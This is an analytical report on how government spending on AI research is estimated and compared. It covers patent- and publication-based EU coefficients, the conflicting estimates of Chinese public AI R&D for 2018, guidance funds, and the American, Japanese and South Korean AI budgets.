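Fonteneau and colleagues use patents because detailed data on companies' AI spending are not readily available, while patent records cover all the countries they compare. They assume that a country's mix of patents reflects its mix of research and development (R&D). They add publications for R&D because they consider them a better sign of fundamental research. They present the results as broad estimates and acknowledge that spending may not translate into patents one for one.

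Patent data are a reasonable starting point for private research but a much weaker one for public grants. A university team that studies how neural networks work is likely to publish a paper and release its code for free. It may have nothing to patent and no interest in patenting. Patents also lag behind research. The 2023 estimates use patent data for 2021, which reflect even earlier work.

Publications are closer to what grants pay for, but a paper on a clinical trial can cost far more than one in computer science. If AI papers are cheaper than average, AI's share of papers will be higher than its share of spending. The opposite could be true for universities that train large models.

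The choice between the two measures has a very large effect. This can be seen by applying each one separately to the research totals implied by the estimate:

| | Germany | France | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of patents | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| AI share of publications | 15.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Published estimate of AI R&D, using the average | €10.8 billion | €3.9 billion | €1.0 billion |
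| Using patents only | €3.1 billion | €1.4 billion | €0.2 billion |
| Using publications only | €18.5 billion | €6.4 billion | €1.9 billion |

For Germany, the highest figure is six times the lowest, and nothing in the data shows that the right answer lies halfway between them. Because the publication shares are so much larger than the patent shares, they make up more than four-fifths of the coefficient in all three countries. For research, the method therefore mostly measures how many AI papers a country's researchers write.

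The published range does not reflect this uncertainty. The team calculated the low and high figures by multiplying each coefficient by one minus or one plus its standard deviation, which measures how much the coefficient varies between countries. For example, AI's share of patents averages 3.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, or 0.024. Multiplying 3.1% by 1.024 gives 3.2%, whereas adding the standard deviation would give 5.5%. The range for R&D is therefore very small because the coefficients are small numbers, not because anyone knows them precisely.

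A second test replaced some of the patent coefficients with averages that draw on other data. The EU total fell by 6%, to €242 billion, but national totals changed much more. France's fell by 17% and Romania's rose by 77%. The test kept the same R&D coefficients, so the research figures did not change and their reliability remains untested here.

Using patents to estimate AI investment causes the most problems in small countries. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the 2021 data, so the main estimate gives them no AI investment in hardware, software or telecoms equipment. In Lithuania, AI patents were 133% of ICT patents, which is possible because the two definitions only partly overlap. This would imply that Lithuania spent more on AI hardware than on all hardware. Several other small countries have ratios such as one half, one third and one quarter, which suggests that they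 are based on very few patents. If so, one more patent application could change a national estimate by hundreds of millions of euros.

The coefficients for staff can produce equally implausible results. No country-level count of AI specialists was available, so the team used the number of places on university courses with AI content instead. On that basis, 57% of Romania's IT specialists work on AI and none of Slovenia's do, and Romania's AI specialists appear to earn €3.6 billion in total, the same as Sweden's.

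Estimated changes over time are not much more reliable. Estimated EU investment in AI data and equipment fell in 2023, but Fonteneau and colleagues attribute this largely to a decline in AI's share of patents. Estimated investment in AI R&D grew by 12.7% between 2019 and 2023, while investment in AI software and databases grew by 142%. This difference does not show that Europe neglected research in favour of software, because the two series use different coefficients and the one for software depends entirely on patents.

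The international rules for national accounts adopted in March 2025 give AI systems their own entry under computer software for the first time, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national figures on AI investment by 2029 or 2030. These will measure the value of AI systems that organisations build or buy. A university grant that leads to a better theory of machine learning but no AI system that anyone owns would probably still appear only as research.

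## China: what is published and what analysts have inferred

The OECD's 2021 search of grant records covered no Chinese funders, and China's government publishes no total for its spending on AI research. Analysts have had to estimate it from official science budgets and the few programmes that describe their projects. Two American studies did this for 2018 and reached very different figures.

Acharya and Arnold (2019), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* that China's government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI R&D. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Science and Technology Policy Institute in Washington, found $138 million that might be comparable with US federal spending outside defence. They concluded in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence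 R&D* that nobody could credibly estimate the national total.

### What the government publishes

China's central government spent 387.7 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The ministry plans to raise this by 10% in 2026, to 426.4 billion yuan, and to increase spending on basic research by 16.3%. Science and technology is one of seven main items of central spending, along with defence, education and debt interest, but AI has no item of its own.

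China's central budget figures do not include local government spending, according to MERICS's *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances*. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts the full science and technology budget for 2025 at 1.24 trillion yuan. The central government's part was about 398 billion yuan, so local governments apparently provide around two-thirds of the total. According to CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget*, the annual budget report gives only a handful of central categories and no detailed breakdown of national spending.

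Project-level information is available for two sources of funding. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research, has 41.86 billion yuan (about $6.15 billion) for its main grant line in 2026, up 6.09%, according to CGTN (2026). The National Key R&D Programmes pay for applied work with set technical targets, and the science ministry publishes their calls for proposals. The table shows what Colvin and colleagues could find in 2019 on these two sources and on the "megaprojects", large national programmes that each aim at a breakthrough in one technology.

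| Funding | What outsiders could see | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Science foundation | Title, recipient, direct funding and subject code of each award | Abstracts, except through a subscription database |
| National Key Programmes | Project descriptions in the calls; winners and amounts | Which level of government paid; money added by the winners |
| Megaprojects | Calls for four programmes | Amounts for individual projects; documents for most programmes |

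The largest gap is institutional funding. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives 170 billion yuan for the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2023 and 42.8 billion yuan for the science foundation. Luong describes both sums as basic research funding, but they come from the two bodies' departmental budgets, so the academy's figure probably includes other work and running costs. Even so, the academy, with about four times the foundation's budget, does much of its research without publishing searchable grant descriptions.

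Local governments publish a separate budget for each department. For example, the 2026 budget of Shenzhen's science and technology bureau (深圳市科技创新局) has separate tables by function and by economic type. Adding up AI research spending from such documents would mean finding the right departments in every province and city. Local funding schemes are also much less standardised than central ones, and defence research has no public budget.

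### Building an estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold started with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which show 832.7 billion yuan of central and local spending on science and technology. Only part of this was R&D. The ministry listed 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for "technical research and development", which they treated as experimental development. The rest included administration, social science, popular science and a large unexplained sum.

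For each kind of research, the analysts looked for a programme with project descriptions, estimated AI's share of it and applied that share to the whole category. This method uses the same arithmetic as AI intensity coefficients, but takes the shares from Chinese funding records instead of patents and papers.

Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of basic research funding in two ways. A search of the science foundation's 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own figures for its largest programme show 1.2% under AI, or 3.2% with automation included. They settled on an estimate of 1% to 3%.

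The analysts estimated AI's share of applied research and development spending at 3% to 10%, based on calls from the National Key Programmes. They had no defence programme to examine, so they assumed a share of 1% to 10% for defence.

| | Total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
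| Defence research, inferred | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 |

At 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the total is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold have very low confidence in these exact numbers. They ask readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, which is probably a few billion dollars and at most closer to $10 billion.

The evidence is strongest for basic research, which contributes only 2 billion of the 57.5 billion yuan at the top of the range. The foundation's grants made up at least 40% of all the basic research in the accounts. For applied work, Acharya and Arnold read calls worth 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4% of the 371.8 billion to which they applied the result. Those calls dated from October 2018 to August 2019, so China mostly paid for that work after the year in question.

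Estimates also depend on which official source is used. For 2017, the finance ministry's three research categories add up to 396 billion yuan, while the National Bureau of Statistics reported 349 billion yuan of government-funded R&D. Acharya and Arnold used the ministry's figures because the bureau had not yet published figures for 2018.

### Why the same calls contain 22 or 85 AI projects

The calls described 594 sub-projects, usually in a few words. Acharya and Arnold applied two keyword rules to them.

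Under the strict rule, a description had to mention AI, data mining, or an intelligent or smart system or form of control. A search for machine learning terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning" found nothing, because the descriptions didn't name techniques. In total, 22 sub-projects, or 3.7%, met the strict rule.

Under the generous rule, a sub-project counted as AI if its own description or that of the whole programme included words such as "smart", "intelligent", "robot" or "autonomous". By this rule, 85 sub-projects (14.3%) counted as AI.

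Three examples show the difference. The first is from a real call, and the other two are invented.

| Sub-project | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI-based services for new businesses | Yes | Yes |
| Longer-lasting gears, in a programme on intelligent robots | No | Yes |
| Flood forecasts that use a neural network, described only as "better flood forecasts" | No | No |

The generous rule includes hardware that may involve no AI research, and neither rule counts AI that the description doesn't mention. Such omissions are probably common in calls this brief, so the true total could be higher than even the generous count.

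The calls gave a budget for each programme but not for each sub-project. Acharya and Arnold divided every programme's money equally among its sub-projects, which put AI's share at 3% under the strict rule and 13% under the generous one. They then lowered the upper figure to 10% because much of the extra money was for robots and "smart" infrastructure. This is reasonable, but it cut the upper estimate by about 11 billion yuan, as much as their entire low estimate for applied research.

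### Inferring a defence figure

The individual lines in the 2018 accounts add up to 523.9 billion yuan, which leaves 308.8 billion unexplained. The researchers Yutao Sun and Cong Cao had earlier treated a similar gap in the central government's 2011 accounts as military spending, of which a little under 60% was R&D. Acharya and Arnold applied the same reasoning to 2018. They took 60% of the 308.8 billion yuan, or about 185 billion, and then 1% to 10% of that, which gives 1.8 billion to 19 billion.

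Both ends of this range assume that all of the unexplained money was military, which Acharya and Arnold consider highly unlikely. The actual figure could therefore be lower than 1.8 billion yuan. If none of the unexplained money was military, the low estimate for all AI research falls to 11.7 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion.

The high end of the estimate assumes that the unexplained local spending was military. A note in the study divides the unexplained 308.8 billion yuan into 88 billion of central spending and 300 billion of local spending, but these add up to 388 billion, so one of them must be wrong. If the central figure is right, more than two-thirds of the supposed defence money came from local governments, which Sun and Cao's analysis had not covered. Counting only the central 88 billion yuan would reduce the top of the overall estimate from $8.4 billion to about $6.4 billion.

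The method could also miss military research, because anything the armed forces pay for from the separate defence budget (1.9 trillion yuan in 2026) would not appear in the science accounts.

### A count that stops at $138 million

Colvin and colleagues asked the narrower question of how much Chinese spending could fairly be compared with the official figure for US civilian AI research. They counted only money that came from the central government, went mainly to AI and to R&D, and was likely to materialise. They used the American definition of core AI, which excludes projects that belong mainly to another area of computing, such as robotics or networks.

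The estimate for the science foundation counts funding under five subject codes as AI, including machine learning and natural language processing. These codes received 210 million yuan ($32 million) across the seven funding schemes examined, which made up about 70% of the foundation's direct research funding. The estimate would leave out an AI project funded by the medical or earth science department.

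Analysts had both the calls and the awards for 62 National Key Programmes, worth 22 billion yuan. A keyword search found 61 projects with a possible link to AI. After reading each description, the analysts kept 11, worth 162 million yuan ($24 million). Many of the others used the words "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with it.

The third programme was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence megaproject, which China launched in 2018 with a call worth 870 million yuan. Ten of its 16 research tasks fitted the definition. The government hadn't published the amount for each task, so Colvin and colleagues assumed an equal split and counted 540 million yuan, or $82 million.

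More than half of the $138 million therefore comes from one new megaproject, whose budget the analysts assumed to cover several years. If that budget were spread evenly over four years, the megaproject would add about $20 million to 2018, and the total would be about $77 million.

Neither figure is an estimate of what China spends on AI research. Colvin and colleagues call theirs a lower bound, since it leaves out institutes, local governments, most megaprojects and any AI work inside robotics projects. It also can't be compared directly with the official US figure for core AI, $654 million in the budget request for fiscal year 2020, because the US figure covers all civilian agencies and the Chinese one covers only three programmes.

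### How much of the gap is extrapolation

Colvin and colleagues worked out what both studies imply for the same three programmes, so readers can go from one result to the other in steps.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Three programmes, as Colvin and colleagues count them | $138 million | $138 million |
| The same programmes, using Acharya and Arnold's figures | $211 million | $452 million |
| All civilian research | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
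| All civilian research and inferred defence research | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion |

The figure in the second row is 1.5 to 3.3 times the figure in the first, mostly because it uses a broader definition of AI. Most of the gap in this comparison comes from extrapolating the result to all civilian research, which multiplies it by another 8 to 13. Including defence adds a further 20% to 50%.

But the table understates how much Colvin and colleagues' narrower definition lowers the estimate, because they examined about 60% more money from the Key Programmes. They counted 0.7% of the money they examined as AI research, compared with 3% to 13% for Acharya and Arnold. If Acharya and Arnold had applied Colvin and colleagues' shares to the ministry's totals, they would have estimated roughly $0.5 billion of civilian AI research instead of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

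The Key Programmes also show how the definitions differ. Colvin and colleagues found 61 projects by keyword, of which 44 fitted either AI or a neighbouring area such as robotics, data analysis or health technology. Those 44 were worth about 772 million yuan, or 3.5% of the money examined, which is close to Acharya and Arnold's strict result of 3%. The two estimates differ because Colvin and colleagues then assigned most of that money to areas other than AI.

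They objected to extending any such share to the whole country for two reasons. The science foundation and the Key Programmes account for only about 10% of China's government spending on civilian R&D, and the other 90% is harder to examine. Both studies also covered programmes already known to fund AI, so AI's share of the rest may well be lower.

These objections weaken any precise figure, and they apply to the low end of Acharya and Arnold's range as much as the high end. They do less to weaken the study's main conclusion, that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on public AI research. China's three research categories totaled $63 billion across all subjects in 2018. Even $20 billion for AI would have been almost a third of that, and China was also paying for space stations, vaccines and crop breeding.

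### Why guidance funds are not research spending

The largest sums in reports about Chinese AI usually come from guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds. A central or local government announces a fund's target size and typically provides 20% to 30% of that amount, according to Luong. State-owned companies, state banks and private investors are supposed to supply the rest. The fund then buys shares in companies, either directly or through smaller funds. If the companies succeed, the government often accepts a limited return so that the other investors earn more.

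These investments finance companies, which can spend the money on marketing or cleaning as well as on research. GBARD excludes such investments in any case. A comparison that included them for China would also have to include investment in AI companies in other countries.

Announced sizes are a poor guide even to investment. Acharya and Arnold made a separate estimate for guidance funds, using deliberately generous assumptions:

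| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced targets of 48 funds that might invest in AI | $628 billion |
| Money raised by late 2018, if these funds had raised a third of their targets | $209 billion |
| Money invested in 2018, at 20% a year | About $40 billion |
| Part invested in AI businesses, at 5% to 20% | $2–8 billion |

The result is at most 1.3% of the announced total. The top of the range is probably still too high, since Colvin and colleagues estimate that all venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies, including private money, was about $6 billion in 2018.

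The headline figure for Shanghai's AI fund, $15 billion over ten years, can mislead because it was an investment fund's target. Acharya and Arnold report that the fund began work in August 2019 with a tenth of that amount. In a summary of the two studies, CSET quotes Gregory Allen, then at another Washington think tank, who compared the $15 billion with DARPA's $2 billion over five years, which was for research. Allen concluded that a Chinese provincial government might outspend the US federal government.

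Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, puts the capital committed to guidance funds by the end of 2024 at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). This is the registered capital of 2,178 funds across all industries, including some infrastructure funds, not the money investors had paid in.

### How $70 billion became a research budget

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, told an audience in Washington that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not mention research, say that the government was paying, or publish a method. "Total spending on AI systems" could include a bank buying fraud detection software or a city buying cameras. Acharya and Arnold traced how this figure was later used.

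Within days, the news site Military.com reported the forecast in an article about China leaving the United States behind. A year later, an opinion article in *The Hill* set the $70 billion beside the Pentagon's plan to invest about $4 billion in AI research and development. The sentence about China still referred only to "spending on AI", but a reader would naturally assume that both figures measured research spending and conclude that China's government was spending more than seventeen times as much as the Pentagon.

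Official accounts rule out the $70 billion figure, because it is more than the $63 billion that China's central and local governments reported spending on R&D in all subjects in 2018.

In 2025, China Banking News mistakenly listed the 1.24 trillion yuan budget for all science and technology under the heading "Government spending on AI". Using that figure for AI would overstate public spending on AI research many times over.

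### Figures for 2025 and 2026

There is no newer estimate that covers the same ground as the two studies of 2018. The figures in circulation measure other things.

The best-known estimate is that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI between 2000 and 2023. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) takes this figure from the AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, reports that local government venture funds invested $912 billion in several industries, of which roughly $184 billion went to nearly 10,000 AI-related companies. The two figures are almost certainly the same estimate, so they don't confirm each other.

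Haag and Wang disagree about the period. Haag writes that the $184 billion was invested over the past decade, which would mean about $18 billion a year. Spread over the 24 years from 2000 to 2023, it would be less than $8 billion a year. Wang uses the longer period but puts AI's share of the funds' money at nearly a quarter, while Haag's figures imply a fifth. If governments supplied only 20% to 30% of the funds' capital, the directly public part of the $184 billion would be $37 billion to $55 billion, although some of the other investors were also state-owned.

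The AI Index uses the $184 billion to qualify its figures for private investment. China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* reports $12.4 billion of private AI investment in China in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States. The Next Web (2026) cites the index's warning that the Chinese figure "likely understates" total spending because it excludes state funds. The warning is fair, but the $184 billion covers 24 years and the $12.4 billion covers one, so adding them would not give an annual total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on public investment in AI, but its procurement data come from the United States and Europe.

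China has also set up new national funds. Wang describes a 60 billion yuan fund for the AI industry, launched in January 2025, and a 100 billion yuan venture capital fund for AI, quantum technology, chips, medicine and other priorities. Part of the AI fund's money came from an existing fund for the chip industry, so counting the AI and chip funds in full would count some money twice. The venture capital fund appears to be the one that Haag values at about $138 billion over 20 years. That figure is the trillion yuan the government hopes the fund will attract from regional and private investors. The fund itself is worth about $14 billion, or $0.7 billion a year over 20 years.

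Forecasts of capital spending are larger. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* reports that Bank of America expected 600 billion to 700 billion yuan of AI capital expenditure in China in 2025, with up to 400 billion from government. Capital expenditure is spending on assets such as data centres and chips, and most of it falls outside R&D. The 400 billion yuan is also more than the central government spent on all science and technology that year, so it can't be part of the central science budget.

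| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 426.4 billion yuan | 2026 | Central science and technology budget, all subjects |
| 41.9 billion yuan | 2026 | Science foundation's main grant line, all subjects |
| 870 million yuan | 2018 call, probably for several years | Research in the AI megaproject |
| 60 billion yuan | From 2025, over several years | Capital of the national AI industry fund |
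| $184 billion | 2000–2023, or "past decade" | Funds' investment in AI-related companies |
| Up to 400 billion yuan | 2025 forecast | Government capital expenditure on AI |

Only the megaproject figure is for AI research, and it is eight years old. The government plans to run the megaproject until 2030, so one call in its first year is weak evidence of its present size. In its 2026 report, the finance ministry promises faster progress on major science and technology programmes in general, and mentions AI in robots among the industries it will support.

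The 2018 estimate can be updated very roughly. The national science and technology budget for 2025 was about 49% larger than actual spending in 2018, so if the AI shares had stayed the same, Acharya and Arnold's range would now be about 20 billion to 86 billion yuan. But the shares have probably risen. By Acharya and Arnold's count, the science foundation's AI grants had already doubled between 2014 and 2018, before large language models arrived. If AI's share at the foundation were 10%, its AI grants would total about 4 billion yuan in 2026, compared with 0.4 billion to 1.3 billion at the shares they used for 2018.

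### Whether outsiders can still repeat the count

A proper update would require the project records again. In 2019, Colvin and colleagues could download the foundation's awards from its public website and check them against its annual report. For three funding schemes, the download contained 479 of the 494 AI projects that the report listed. They also found funding calls for 64 of the 65 Key Programmes they looked for.

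There is good evidence that budgets and calls for proposals have remained public since then, but less evidence that awards have. Luong cites a December 2023 foundation call for six generative AI projects, along with departmental budgets for that year. The foundation's and Shenzhen's 2026 budgets are also public. None of these documents shows which projects won money or how much they received. In these studies, the most recent successful download of individual awards was in 2019.

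Websites can also disappear. Acharya and Arnold used a list of state laboratories that a Dutch consultancy had compiled from a Chinese government site in 2018. When they published in December 2019, the site was accessible only through archived copies. Anyone planning a new count should first check that the foundation's award database and the science ministry's award notices still open from abroad, and save a copy of whatever they use. Without those records, a count could fall back on the funding acknowledgments in research papers, which cover China well but don't give amounts.

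## Putting national AI figures on a common basis

Tianjin, like Shanghai, announced a $15 billion fund for its AI industry, and American commentators compared the sum with US federal spending on AI research. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) gives this as an example of a misleading comparison. The $15 billion was a fund's target, not a year's research spending, and it did not appear to come from China's central government. Figures from any two countries can be checked in the same way, by establishing whether each is a target or a year's research spending and which level of government the money comes from.

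### Four tests for a spending figure

In their 2020 study of Chinese programmes, Colvin and colleagues treated an amount as comparable with US federal spending only if they could establish that:

- the central government provided the money
- it went mainly to AI
- it went mainly to research and development (R&D)
- the government was likely to spend it.

The last test sorts spending into four grades of certainty. Spending is "actual" once the money has been spent and "estimated" while the year's spending is still under way. It is "budgeted" if an established programme has a budget for the coming year. Anything less certain is "aspirational", including the maximum that a programme might spend over its lifetime.

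| Chinese funding | Central government? | AI? | R&D? | Likely to be spent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science foundation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National Key Programmes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI megaproject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Guidance funds | Partly | No | No | No |

The Key Programmes only partly pass, because their documents often don't show which level of government paid. Companies also won 21.5% of the projects, and some of these companies may have been improving products they already sold, work that American statistics exclude from business R&D. For the megaproject, only the planned budget is public.

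The central-government test is the most open to challenge. Local governments provide about two-thirds of China's science and technology budget, so leaving them out shrinks China's total far more than Britain's. Colvin and colleagues considered including local money, but found that while this would make the Key Programmes fully comparable, they still could not produce a credible national total.

### Adjusting for years, currencies and grant rules

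A figure that passes all four tests may still need adjusting before anyone can compare it with another.

Multi-year totals have to be divided into annual amounts. MEXT's *Global trends in AI-related R&D*, part of a Japanese government white paper, reports about $500 million for 25 AI institutes led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NITRD, which coordinates US federal computing research, gives annual figures for these institutes of $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 and $69.0 million in fiscal 2024. The $500 million total is therefore four to seven times a single year's funding.

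New awards also differ from spending, and the gap widens when funding grows quickly. Suppose that a government awards *A* this year in grants that last *n* years, that its awards have been growing at a rate *g*, and that researchers spend each grant evenly. Spending this year is

(A / n) × [1 + 1/(1 + g) + … + 1/(1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹]

If a country awards $100 million in new four-year grants this year, pays grants out evenly, and has increased its awards by 50% a year, its spending this year on new and earlier grants is 25 + 16.7 + 11.1 + 7.4, or about $60 million. A country that reports awards would therefore appear to spend two-thirds more than an identical country that reports spending. The two figures would be equal if awards were not growing.

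The choice of currency conversion method matters most for countries with low prices. The Korea Times (2026) converts South Korea's 35.5 trillion won R&D budget to $23.9 billion, using a market exchange rate of about 1,485 won to the dollar. Purchasing power rates are based instead on what money buys in each country. For China, the OECD's totals for all R&D imply that using purchasing power rates roughly doubles the dollar amount.

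The appropriate conversion rate depends on what the money buys. Chinese researchers' salaries reflect Chinese prices, while advanced chips trade on a world market. A grant of 1 million yuan is worth about $147,000 at the market rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar, or $294,000 if doubled to account for lower prices in China. If half the grant pays for salaries and half for chips, doubling only the salary half gives a more sensible figure of about $221,000.

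Grants also cover different costs. Colvin and colleagues report that grants from China's science foundation cannot pay any of the lead researcher's salary, while NSF grants can cover up to two months of it. There are signs that Chinese grants can't fully pay junior researchers either. The foundation's website lists only direct funding, without overheads. Here is how one invented three-year project might look in each country's records:

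| Cost | Full cost | In the American grant | In the Chinese listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher's time | $120,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Junior researchers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Equipment and travel | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| University overheads | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Total | $500,000 | $390,000 | $180,000 |

The American grant looks more than twice as large, although the research is identical. In both countries the university has to cover the remaining cost, often with other public money.

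Colvin and colleagues conclude that the Chinese foundation's spending can be compared with the US federal total but not with NSF's spending. That distinction is hard to maintain, because NSF provides about a third of the civilian money that the US government classes mainly as AI.

### The American count

The United States is the best place to see how much the definition of AI matters because it publishes an official figure for AI research every year. NITRD's core AI category leaves out projects that belong mainly to another area of computing. The category includes new methods for machine vision and research on weaknesses specific to AI systems. NITRD classifies a robot that uses machine vision as robotics, and the use of AI to defend a computer network as cybersecurity.

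NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, has the latest figures for core AI and for the AI work in other categories.

| Fiscal year | Core AI (millions) | AI work in other categories (millions) | Total (millions) | Increase from including the other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, requested, civilian only | $654.4 | $319.1 | $973.5 | 49% |
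| 2024, actual | $2,237.0 | $1,674.3 | $3,911.3 | 75% |
| 2025, estimated | $2,357.4 | $1,833.9 | $4,191.3 | 78% |
| 2026, requested | $1,834.0 | $988.8 | $2,822.8 | 54% |

The later rows include DARPA and the rest of the defence department. Without defence spending, the 2025 estimate is $1,604 million mainly for AI and $1,733 million in other categories, so the broader definition now more than doubles the civilian total.

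More than half of that $1,733 million comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which doesn't seem to have counted its AI spending project by project. In each of the three latest years, NIH attributes to AI 40.3% of its large-scale data research, 37.7% of its work on human-computer interaction and 24.3% of its computing infrastructure. These constant shares suggest that NIH applied AI intensity coefficients to broader budgets. If so, its reported AI spending rises and falls with those budgets, regardless of how much AI research it actually funds.

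In the 2026 request, NIH's AI figure falls by about 40%. The White House proposed cutting the whole agency's budget by about the same share, but Congress refused. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts the request for NIH at roughly $27 billion to $30 billion and the final budget at about $47.5 billion. Congress gave all five agencies covered in Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. The fall to $2.8 billion is therefore poor evidence that American AI research has shrunk.

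Even figures for a single past year change. NITRD first put the enacted AI budget for 2024 at $2,977.5 million, and its "actual" figure is 31% higher. NITRD explains that agencies tend to fund more proposals in high-priority areas than they planned. Agencies may also have changed what they count. The "actual" figure is final budget authority, which is permission to commit money, so it doesn't meet Colvin and colleagues' definition of actual spending.

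Budget announcements can also mix research with computing. Government Executive (2026) reports that the 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, some of it for AI supercomputers. NITRD estimated the department's 2025 AI research at $560 million, excluding its nuclear weapons agency.

### Japan's AI budget

Japan also publishes a national AI total, but it covers much more than research. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts the total at ¥502.7 billion for fiscal 2026, which began in April, up from ¥196.9 billion in fiscal 2025.

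| Heading | Amount (billions) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Creating AI | ¥455.9 | Models, research, chips, supercomputers, communications networks |
| Using AI | ¥43.8 | Job centres, container terminals, farming, military vehicles |
| Working with AI | ¥1.9 | Digital skills and retraining |
| Making AI more trustworthy | ¥1.1 | Research on transparency, studies under the AI law |

The industry ministry plans to spend ¥387.3 billion, or 77% of the total, on one new item, developing AI models that can handle several kinds of data, with robots in mind. *令和８年度予算のポイント* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Finance, lists support for such models as part of a ¥1.2 trillion package for the AI and semiconductor industries. Developing a new model can count as R&D, but it is unclear from the documents how much of the money will pay for computing, or over how many years.

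Without that item the total would be ¥115.4 billion, 41% less than in 2025. Japan's Cabinet Office leaves out any programme whose AI part it can't separate, so other AI research did not necessarily fall by 41%. According to the office's *AI関連の主要な施策について*, some model development in 2025 was part of a ¥161.7 billion communications programme, so it wasn't counted. Some of the apparent growth in 2026 could come from giving this kind of work its own budget line.

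The research on the 2025 list is also varied. It includes ¥10.6 billion for the science ministry's main programme on AI, data and cybersecurity, and ¥10.0 billion for research prototypes of a military drone.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について* lists ¥438.0 billion for AI in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, on top of the main budget. The government agreed the underlying economic package in November 2025, four months before the fiscal year ended, so ministries have probably spent much of the money in 2026. The total includes ¥360.5 billion for creating AI, a heading that here includes making undersea cables more resilient. Both budgets count top-ups to funds, which may pay out over several years.

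Budget requests are a poor guide to final budgets in Japan, as they are in the United States. In an earlier document with the same title as its 2026 summary, Japan's Cabinet Office put the ministries' requests at ¥188.9 billion, excluding items that had no price yet. The final budget was 2.7 times that amount.

Using the general science budget instead would not isolate research spending. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *科学技術関係予算 令和８年度当初予算案 令和７年度補正予算の概要について* (2026) defines that budget to include commercialisation, trials in real conditions and the spread of existing technology.

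### South Korea's AI budget

South Korea publishes a separate figure for AI R&D, so it is easier to separate from other AI spending. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) gives 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for all AI projects in 2026. The government proposed less than a quarter of that amount, 2.3 trillion won, for AI R&D, according to The Asia Business Daily. University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025) gives 35.3 trillion won as the proposal for all R&D, of which AI R&D was 6.5%.

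Some of the 2.3 trillion won still pays for computing, since it helps meet researchers' demand for graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. The rest of the AI budget is harder to divide. K-Moonshot's *The ₩10.1 Trillion AI Budget*, from an unofficial website, lists 2.3 trillion won for R&D, 2.6 trillion for industry and services and 7.5 trillion for talent and infrastructure. The last two alone add up to 10.1 trillion, so the R&D figure must overlap with them.

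The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* reported criticism that the proposal lacked detailed plans and that some projects had skipped the usual preliminary review.

The 2027 proposals are larger again. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) puts AI-related R&D at 4.1 trillion won, up 69.1%. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding*, reports a 67% rise for AI projects in general. The 21.3 trillion won in Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) is a different total because it also covers three industrial "mega-projects", including one for semiconductors.

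### One comparison from start to finish

The table below adjusts four published figures towards a common measure, a national government's spending on civilian AI research in one recent year. Where the records allow more than one choice, it uses a low and a high figure, so each result is an estimated range.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | $4.19bn (2025) | £1.58bn (2026–30) | 13.5–57.5bn yuan (2018) | ¥503bn (2026) |
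| One recent year | $4.19bn | £256m | 20–86bn yuan | ¥503–941bn |
| Civilian only | $3.34bn | £256m | 17–58bn yuan | ¥492–930bn |
| Research only | $3.04bn | £143–256m | 17–58bn yuan | ¥37–785bn |
| Narrow or broad definition of AI | $1.60–3.04bn | £143m–1.1bn | 4.8–58bn yuan | ¥37–785bn |
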